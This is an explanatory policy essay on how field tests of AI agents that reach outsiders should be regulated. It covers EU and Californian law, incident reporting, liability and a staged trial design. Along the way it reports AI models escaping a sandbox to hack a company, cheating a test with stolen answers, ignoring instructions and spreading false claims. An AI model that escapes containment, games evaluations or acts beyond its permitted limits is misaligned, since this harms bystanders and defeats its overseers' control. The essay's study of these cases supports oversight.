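Article 60 does not apply to the purchasing agent that writes to 1,000 small businesses, because buying flowers at a discount is not on the Annex III list. The developer therefore needs no testing plan, approval or consent. The developer would need all three if the agent wrote to a florist about her application for a job.

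Some of this difference is reasonable. A bad decision about a job can cost someone a year's income, while a bargaining email takes ten minutes to deal with. But the Act classifies systems by purpose and takes little account of how many strangers an agent can reach. A general-purpose agent has no single purpose, and the AI Village agents sent their false claims to charities and journalists while doing an assignment that no list of sensitive uses would include.

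Since 2 August 2026, AI providers have had to tell people in the EU when they are dealing with an AI system, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations* explains. This duty probably covers an agent that a developer tests on real businesses, so the florist could ignore the message if she does not want to haggle with software. But she still would not know that the message was part of a test, or that the company might never buy anything, which is what she most needs to know before she checks her stock.

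### Who had to report the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The legal question was whether OpenAI had to tell anyone afterwards. Neither consent nor an approved plan was at issue, because OpenAI had meant to keep the models in a sealed environment.

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines the definition of "critical safety incident", which New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share.

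The definition has four categories. Three require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The break-in caused no such harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if two further conditions are met.

It is not clear that the models deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have used every means available without hiding anything.

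The law also excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking skills in a controlled setting, not to see whether its models would deceive OpenAI and attack a real company. Arnold and Llerena therefore have a better reading of the exclusion than KQED, which took it to cover the whole test.

The hardest condition to meet is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". A break-in that injured nobody and did limited financial damage falls far short of mass casualties. Someone could argue that the models' ability to escape and hack a company unprompted demonstrates such a risk, but a developer's lawyers could easily argue the opposite.

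Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether a model was deceptive, or how dangerous its behaviour was, until someone has investigated. The law makes reporting depend on the findings of an investigation that the report itself ought to prompt. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in areas such as hacking, and security failures, even when nobody is harmed. Because the reports these laws require are short, widening the duty would add fairly little to developers' work.

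Developers might run fewer evaluations if they had to report what they found. Arnold and Llerena propose a minimum standard for testing, so that companies cannot avoid reports by skipping tests. They would also protect confidential information and let companies report less-urgent incidents at regular intervals.

Even if SB 53 had applied, it would have done little for the people affected. A report under the law contains little more than the date and a brief summary, and it goes to the state, not the public. KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, so a company hacked in an escaped test may have to disclose the breach even though the tester does not. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it strong but thought more work remained. The governor had vetoed his earlier bill and signed this one only after industry pressure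 had softened it.

The EU's duty is broader. Companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An intrusion that exposed Europeans' personal data could qualify even if it injured no one. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the break-in was reportable and notes that OpenAI informed the AI Office.

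The duty had applied since August 2025, but the AI Office's full enforcement powers were not due to start until August 2026, or August 2027 for models already on the market before the duty began, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. Herbosch warns that future incidents may not be reportable. An incident involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Developers often use their newest models internally, with fewer safeguards, months before releasing them.

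### Control incidents and near-misses

Three American agencies responsible for standards, intelligence and cyber defence responded to the summer's incidents in October. The NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.)

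The agencies define a *control incident* as an event in which an agent takes a significant, "uninstructed" action that breaches its operator's explicit or implicit limits on the task or weakens human oversight. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it, so misbehavior caused by a hacker's malicious instructions does not count. A *near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, it is a near-miss if a tester discovers an open internet connection before the agent does.

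An ordinary cybersecurity incident is defined by its target, such as a breached database, while a control incident is defined by its source, the agent. The Hugging Face break-in was both. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the visa applications an Anthropic model filed on a live government website also fit the definition of a control incident, although they involved no hacking.

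This definition helps an operator keep control of its agents, but it is not much help in deciding what bystanders are owed. The Zurich bots posed as abuse survivors under a procedure that the researchers had designed and supervised, so their comments were hardly uninstructed. The 1,000 emails to small businesses would not count either, however much time they wasted. But an agent that bypasses a restriction inside a sealed network can cause a control incident without affecting anyone outside it.

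Some of the recommended practices would have helped in 2026. They include limiting an agent's network access to a list of approved addresses where possible, sending its traffic through a monitored gateway and building ways to stop it quickly. Another is to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", which would have helped Anthropic and Irregular, neither of which checked the internet connection. Operators are also advised to set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, had no such channel when an agent published an attack on him.

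Under the last three practices, operators coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. None of the ten covers getting outsiders' permission before a test, which is reasonable in a document on accidents, but a developer could follow all ten and still run a deliberate test on people who know nothing about it. How to divide responsibility among several companies is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the roles of model developers, deployers and users as future work.

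### A demand from the White House

About a week before the agencies published their practices, the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose their models' incidents "immediately" and to repair any harm without delay. It then put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing a way for companies to report incidents. Hoefer says the task force covers more than the voluntary practices do, including hacks and jailbreaks, in which a person tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards.

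The demand was a statement by a task force, not a law or regulation, so a court could not enforce it. These companies may still comply because they want the government's goodwill and contracts, but they would have to guess what counts as an incident and how soon is "immediately".

### Guidance from Australia and Singapore

Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, published on 12 November 2026, covers tests in which an agent can run code or use credentials and networks, or in which testers have reduced a model's safeguards to see how well it can hack. It advises testers to work out beforehand how an agent could misuse its tools and permissions, to give it short-lived credentials that they can quickly revoke, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

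The Australian guidance also warns against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. This usefully supplements the American practices, which advise operators to tell agents clearly what is off limits. Clear instructions are easy to give and worth having, but Anthropic's models went on attacking real systems after being told that they had no internet access. The Australian guidance mainly addresses the senior leaders who authorise such tests, which is sensible because an engineer who inherits a badly planned test may have no power to cancel it.

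The Singapore Consensus, which began in 2025 as a shared list of research priorities for AI safety, addressed validated deployment in 2026. If an agent will deal with the public, validating it before deployment still requires some evidence from field tests, so someone has to decide who can consent to them.

Of all these documents, only the European and state laws are binding:

| Rule or guidance | Legal status | Whom the tester tells or asks |
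|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 60 and 61 | Binding | The authority and the participants, before the test |
| EU duty to report serious incidents | Binding on providers of the most powerful models | The AI Office, afterwards |
| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers | The state, within 15 days of discovery |
| White House demand | A statement; the reporting process was still in design in October 2026 | The federal government, "immediately" |
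| American practices on incidents | Voluntary | Affected parties, the government and the public, afterwards |
| Australian guidance | Voluntary | Mainly concerns containment |
| Singapore Consensus | Not binding | Mainly concerns research and deployment |

### Paying afterwards instead of asking first

The CLAIM Act, which is still a proposal, would impose liability after harm instead of requiring consent beforehand. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed described this choice in 1972. Under a "property rule", nobody may take something without its owner's agreement. Under a "liability rule", someone may take it without asking but must pay a price that a court sets. Article 60 protects participants with a property rule, while a liability law could cover everyone under a liability rule.

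The main advantage of liability is that it can protect people who could not have been identified in advance. Anthropic could not ask the owners of the 15 systems that ran its model's malicious package for consent, but it could pay them. Under liability, no single resident can block a useful test or hold out for money, and regulators don't have to foresee every way an agent might go wrong. The tester, which knows the most about the agent, has a financial reason to anticipate those failures.

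Suppose a test has a 1% chance of doing $2 million of damage to outsiders, and a second barrier that would prevent it costs $5,000. The expected damage is $20,000, so a tester that expects to pay for all of it will buy the barrier. But if victims discover and prove only one case in ten, the tester expects to pay only $2,000 and saves money by leaving the barrier out.

A serious weakness of liability is that victims may never discover the harm. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in. Courts could multiply damages by ten, for example, to make up for undiscovered cases, but they would have to guess the right multiplier. It would be better to require testers to tell their victims, so liability depends on the kind of reporting duty that SB 53 failed to provide.

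Incident reporting and liability can also work against each other. Hoefer notes that a candid incident report, which records what failed and when engineers knew, could be as useful to a plaintiff as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A company that expects to pay damages for every admission will write vaguer reports. One solution is to keep near-miss reports out of court, since nobody has suffered a loss to sue over, while giving victims full access to the facts of their own case.

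Money is also a poor remedy for some harms, such as a death or a leaked database. A small company may go bankrupt before it pays, unless the law requires insurance. People will rarely go to court over small losses, such as the florist's ten minutes.

The more serious objection is that a right to compensation does not let people refuse to take part in a test. The members of r/ChangeMyView did not want to argue with invented abuse survivors, even if they were paid for it. A tester that already has a list of the people it will contact has no good reason to leave them to sue afterward when it could ask for their consent first.

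Liability suits accidents much better than consent does, because a tester who never meant to reach anyone could not have asked for consent. The EU requires developers of high-risk systems to get participants' consent to a test, and holds them liable for damage even after participants have agreed. But Article 60 of the AI Act relies on existing liability law, so it gives people no new claim if their country's courts do not compensate them for wasted time or for being deceived by software.

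## A staged field trial for an AI agent

A company that wants to try a purchasing agent on small businesses can decide how many businesses the agent writes to at first, what has to go right before it writes to more, and who can stop the trial. The trial could have four stages. This design is hypothetical, and its numbers are illustrative. It borrows from the phases proposed for gene drives and from the trial edits that Wikipedia asks of new bots, and is meant to prevent accidents like those of 2026.

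| | 1. Sealed simulation | 2. Consenting hosts | 3. Capped open trial | 4. Wide release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People exposed | Nobody outside the company | 50 businesses and their staff | Up to 1,000 businesses that never signed up | Any business a customer wants to buy from |
| Permission | From the owners of any real emails used | From each business owner | From a panel of owners, then from each business by notice and opt-out | From a public authority if one has the power, otherwise from the panel; each business can opt out |
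| Limit on reach | A mail server that delivers only to test addresses | A fixed list of addresses; 20 negotiations with each host | 20 businesses, then 200, then 1,000; one negotiation each | Growth in fixed steps; a weekly limit on messages to each business |
| Entry criteria | A written definition of harmful contact; a tested barrier | 3,000 clean simulated negotiations; a tested off switch | 1,000 clean negotiations with hosts | A clean open trial; published counts; money set aside for compensation |
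| Stop rule | Any contact with the outside | Any harmful contact, or any message to an address off the list | Any harmful contact, or complaints from more than 2% of businesses | Any severe harm, or harmful contacts above a published rate |
| Who can invoke it | An automatic monitor or any engineer | Each host for itself; an outside assessor for the whole trial | Each business for itself; the panel or the assessor for the whole trial | Each business for itself; the assessor or a regulator for the whole service |

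The company has to define a harmful contact before the trial starts, or it may fit the definition to the results. A reasonable definition would cover any message that misrepresents who is writing, threatens someone, reveals private information or leads a business to spend money on a fake order. For example, a florist who buys 200 roses for a wedding the agent invented has had a harmful contact, even if the emails were polite.

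### From simulation to strangers

In the sealed stage, the agent bargains with software that plays the shopkeepers. The developer can make this more lifelike by replaying real correspondence. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, did this at OpenAI with old ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. Their worst forecast for one model was for a form of cheating they call "calculator hacking". They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

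Simulation is also quick. The Brazilian bank Nubank ran 100 simulated conversations with its customer-service agent in under ten minutes, according to *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), and found faults before any customer encountered them. The simulation did not extend to the bank's real systems, so Nubank still relied on live tests to decide what to release.

The hosts in the second stage are real businesses whose owners have agreed to haggle with the agent and know that some of its orders are fictional. Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, suggest trusted-tester programmes to find an agent's weaknesses under real-world conditions. The company should pay the hosts for their time. It should also ask them not to involve their suppliers in the trial, because a host cannot consent for a wholesaler she might phone about a price.

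A small trial protects people only if someone stops it when it goes wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods that misbehaved during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that follows the whole course of a task, and then restored limited access. The purchasing agent needs a similar monitor, because each of its emails could look acceptable while the exchange as a whole misleads a florist into holding stock.

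The third stage is the first to include businesses that did not volunteer. At least a week beforehand, a named person at the company tells them in writing that an AI agent may contact them, why it may do so, and how they can refuse with one click. The agent identifies itself in every message, and a real customer is ready to buy. If a business does not answer the notice, the agent may send it one inquiry and no reminders.

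The company could ask every business on its mailing list for explicit consent, but the hosts have already shown how willing businesses behave. Owners who ignore the notice are probably busier or less patient, and the agent will deal with many of them after release. The need to test the agent with these owners justifies sending them one honest inquiry without explicit consent, since it takes no longer to handle than any other customer email, but it doesn't justify a fictional order or a false name. Notice makes the trial somewhat less realistic because an owner who expects a machine may treat it differently, but the company can reduce this problem by announcing a period of a few months instead of an exact date.

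Before any notice goes out, a panel of perhaps twelve owners, chosen at random from the affected trades, reviews the plan and can reject it. Like the residents who reviewed Harvard's laboratory, they would need time and access to experts. They should also know about the wide release, because approving 1,000 emails helps lead to a million a day. Once the trial begins, a single complaint in the first batch of 20 would exceed the 2% limit and pause the trial, which is about right for a batch that size.

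The wide release would take up about 167,000 hours of owners' time every day, assuming a million tasks at ten minutes each. Real orders would make up for much of that time, but more for some owners than for others. The weekly limit therefore has to count messages from all copies of the agent together, or one popular florist could get fifty inquiries in a morning. The service should grow in steps, with a public review of the figures before each one, as San Francisco asked of its driverless taxis.

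### How developers stage releases in 2026

Leading developers already release models in stages, mostly by limiting who can use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes three stages: sandboxed research, deployment inside the company and deployment outside it. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI trains models without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if a monitor detects that the model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

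OpenAI has something like entry criteria as well. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes structured safety documentation as a condition for continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It treats a full safety case, like those used in aviation, as an aspiration. A dangerous ability can also raise the requirements for release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

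Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that OpenAI offers its more permissive hacking model to a small set of highly verified defenders and recommends the ordinary one for most security work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Such an assessor would be a natural choice to hold the power to stop a field trial, since its income does not depend on the launch.

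These arrangements do a lot to keep dangerous tools away from criminals but much less to protect the florist, because she is not a user. An employee testing an agent internally could have it email her months before any customer had access. Of OpenAI's three stages, only the sandbox protects her by design. The trial for the purchasing agent also limits whom the agent can contact, and a developer could enforce that limit at the mail server at any stage.

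### What a clean trial proves

Suppose the 1,000 negotiations with hosts produce no harmful contact. If the negotiations were independent and the true rate of harmful contact were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^1,000. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so a higher rate would probably have produced at least one harmful contact. In general, n runs without a harmful contact give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n on the rate, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is roughly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had more than 30 patients.

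| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the rate | Harmful contacts a day at a million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% (exact formula) | Up to 140,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | Up to 3,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | Up to 30 |
| 3,000,000 | One in a million | Up to 1 |

The bound is an upper limit, not a forecast. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that the rule of three is pessimistic and that the true rate could be zero. But after 1,000 runs, the company cannot tell a rate of zero from one of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 harmful contacts a day. One harmful contact in the trial would raise the bound from 0.3% to nearly 0.5%.

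An open trial could not practically collect three million clean runs, since at 1,000 a day it would take more than eight years. Simulation could do it in about seven months at Nubank's pace, and faster with several batches running at once. But if the simulation understated the rate of harmful contacts as badly as OpenAI's simulation understated calculator hacking, a bound of one harmful contact a day would actually be 21.

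Even these figures hold only if the agent stays the same. *Certified Control* (2021) says that driverless cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers, and that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts test results only for the version tested. An agent's version includes its model, instructions and tools, and a developer may change one of them every week.

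Starting the trial again after each change would be impractical, and it may not be necessary. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that typed commands in a sandbox, to predict the effect of a new safeguard that would refuse risky commands and let the agent try something else. A log of 7,200 earlier episodes was not enough to decide whether either of two versions of the safeguard was acceptable, because it contained no refusals and so did not show what the agent would do after one. The researchers then restarted only the affected episodes from saved states. This led to the same decisions as a live test, used half as many calls to the agent, and exposed no users to the risk. The method assumes that nothing else has changed and that the agent does not behave differently because it knows about the safeguard.

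The businesses also change. A florist who answers patiently in July may be less patient in the week before Valentine's Day, and once an agent is well known, some people will try to trick it. A developer can adjust its figures for a known shift in the mix of tasks, but not for one it did not foresee.

The 1,000 negotiations are also not independent, since they involve only 50 hosts. If every negotiation with the same host went the same way, the trial would contain 50 independent results, and the bound would be about 6%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that assuming independence sometimes, but not always, makes claims about software too optimistic. Failures often cluster because one error corrupts what follows, or because difficult conditions last a while. After a wide release, many copies of the agent could also fail together,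 as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut.

A clean test record gives even less assurance if the agent keeps its progress after a failure. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps, where testers start the agent at each step ten times and it always fails. If each failure in deployment sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make 169 attempts at individual steps before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. If it keeps its progress, it could make only ten. A purchasing agent keeps much of its progress, because it still has an account it has opened or a florist's trust after an unsuccessful email.

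A clean record also covers only the harms that the testers were looking for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next run will produce a new kind of failure. It builds on an old method from ecology and code-breaking, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If five kinds of failure each appeared once in 1,000 negotiations, the estimated chance of a new kind in the next negotiation would be about 0.5%. The paper's bound stays valid however often the developer checks it, whereas an ordinary bound becomes too optimistic if the developer checks every day and stops when the number looks good.

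Readers of a trial's results need to know how many runs it included. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0% may be rounded, and that nobody can assess the rate without the number of runs. A published count can also mislead, because some developers count tasks that the agent attempted up to 30 times each.

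Evidence from outside the trial can reduce the amount of testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) gives an example in which confidence gained before road testing cut the distance a driverless car needed from 275 million miles to 69 million. For an agent, the best such evidence is usually a limit on what it can do. An agent with no access to a bank account cannot empty it, and developers can establish that without three million clean runs. Developers should therefore use trials to measure common, mild harms and rely on containment to prevent rare, severe ones.

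### How far the comparison with organisms and aerosols holds

An agent can be switched off. At a million tasks a day, a 35-second delay would let it start about 400 more, which is far better than waiting several generations for a gene to die out in mosquitoes. But the accounts it has opened, the messages it has sent and any data it has copied remain. OpenAI's long-running model once posted its work on a public site, against its instructions. The company withdrew the post quickly, but other people had already used the idea. Nobody was harmed in that case, but a false accusation or a customer list could spread in the same way.

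A stop rule for an agent must therefore include cleanup. The purchasing company should keep a record of every account and address the agent has used, close the accounts, and notify any business still holding stock for it. It should also keep its complaints address open for some weeks after the last message, much as Oxitec had to keep monitoring after its last release.

A mosquito trial happens in one place, so the people who live there can vote on it. Businesses on a mailing list don't share a location, but they have less need for a collective decision because each can refuse an agent's emails on its own. An agent that enters a forum or marketplace is more like a mosquito, because no single member can keep it out.

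The biggest problem with the comparison is the speed of AI development. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, according to Williams and colleagues, while the trial of engineered mosquitoes in Florida lasted three seasons. If each live stage of the agent's trial took two months, the model would usually change before the trial ended. The company could take the safe option and keep using an older model to deal with strangers. Or it could test each new model in the sealed stage again, then repeat the later stages on a smaller scale, focusing on situations where the new model acts differently.

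A mosquito release is plainly a trial, but a company can call its open trial of an AI agent a beta version or a product launch. The developer will also learn things from the wide release that it could not have learned at any earlier stage. The conditions should therefore depend on how many strangers the agent reaches and what it can do to them, regardless of what the company calls the release.

As with the atmospheric experiments, people may object less to the test than to what it leads to. A florist might not mind one email but might dread a market in which every customer uses an agent to bargain down her prices. An individual opt-out protects her less than it seems to, because she loses sales if her rivals accept agents and she does not. Only a collective body can consider her objection to such a market, which is another reason to have the panel.

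### Objections to a community veto

If a trade association, marketplace or forum can refuse to let the agent deal with its members, one group, or even one angry member of it, could demand a fee or block a trial that everyone else welcomed. This is a small problem for a trial run by email, because the company can leave out anyone who refuses. If 100 of the 1,000 businesses drop out, a clean trial with the other 900 gives a bound of 0.33% instead of 0.30%. The change in who takes part matters more, since those who refuse may be the most likely to complain. Refusers have strong bargaining power only when the trial cannot proceed without them, as with a marketplace on which most florists depend. In that case, a public body could ask for the marketplace's reasons and overrule a refusal that protects only its income.

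The people who exercise a veto may not represent anyone else. A trade association may speak mainly for its largest members. AI delegates might let more people take part. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people tried an agent that interviewed them and then argued for them in a discussion about spending on AI safety. They preferred it to giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone, but most would rather have taken part themselves. In separate simulations, agents gained influence when instructed to write at length or to cooperate less, so an owner who knew how to instruct her delegate would get more than her share.

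A panel picked by lot is simpler and harder to manipulate. The choice of who speaks for a group also matters less if their agreement does not bind its members. If an association wrongly refuses, the company loses one group of businesses from the trial, and if it wrongly agrees, each florist can still opt out.

Vetoes can also deprive people of something useful. In this example, though, part of the benefit is only a transfer. If the agent talks a florist down by $5, the customer gains $5 and the florist loses it. The real gains are the time customers save, the sales that would not otherwise have happened and what the company learns about its agent's faults. These are worth having, but they are weaker grounds for overriding a refusal than dengue was in Florida. There would be a stronger case for overriding refusals if the agent tracked down lost hospital referrals, and a health authority might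 reasonably approve a trial of such an agent over the objections of a few clinics.

A veto binds only the developers who ask for permission. A company that accepts a refusal may fall behind one that deploys its agent unannounced, just as a startup released sulphur dioxide over Mexico while Harvard's balloon never flew. Caution also takes resources, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes safety monitoring that adds 20% to computing overhead during development. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action among the leading developers, combined with government measures that change their incentives. It would also help if email providers and marketplaces accepted only agents with an identifiable operator.

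Spam shows that some careless senders would get through anyway. This is a drawback of asking permission and a reason not to require consent for trivial effects. But it does not justify the careful company sending its agent without asking, which would do nothing to restrain the careless company and would leave the florist with two unwelcome agents.

### Matching permission to effect

These replies suggest that a tester should choose the form of permission according to what the agent could do to outsiders:

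| Possible effect | Example | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| None while the barrier holds | Haggling with simulated shopkeepers | Containment, checked before every run |
| Small, reversible and open | A labelled inquiry with a real customer behind it | Notice, an easy opt-out and a cap on numbers |
| Deception, use of private information, or a real cost in time or money | A fictional order that a florist has to price | Each person's consent beforehand |
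| A change to a space that people share | Posts in a forum for shopkeepers | The community's agreement, plus individual consent to any deception or use of private information |
| Severe or irreversible harm to people nobody can list | An attack on a payment system in use | No live test; containment and simulation only |

The last row is stricter than the rule for driverless cars, even though those can also kill people who can't be identified in advance. A car eventually has to drive on a road, so a regulator may have to accept some danger to bystanders. But a developer can use a copy of a payment system to measure an agent's ability to attack it, and the people who depend on the real system gain nothing from being put at risk.

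A tester should classify the agent by what it could plausibly do if it went wrong, as well as by what the plan says it will do. The purchasing agent is meant to send labelled inquiries, which require notice but not consent. But if it can also read its customers' private letters, it might disclose some to a florist, so the trial would need the consent of everyone whose letters it could reveal. The company can either ask for that consent or remove the agent's access to the letters.

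The number of messages can also move a test from one row to another. A florist can answer one inquiry a week in the time she would give any customer, but ten a day would take up a part-time employee's hours. A company that wants to send that many needs her agreement, even if every message is honest and she didn't object to the first.
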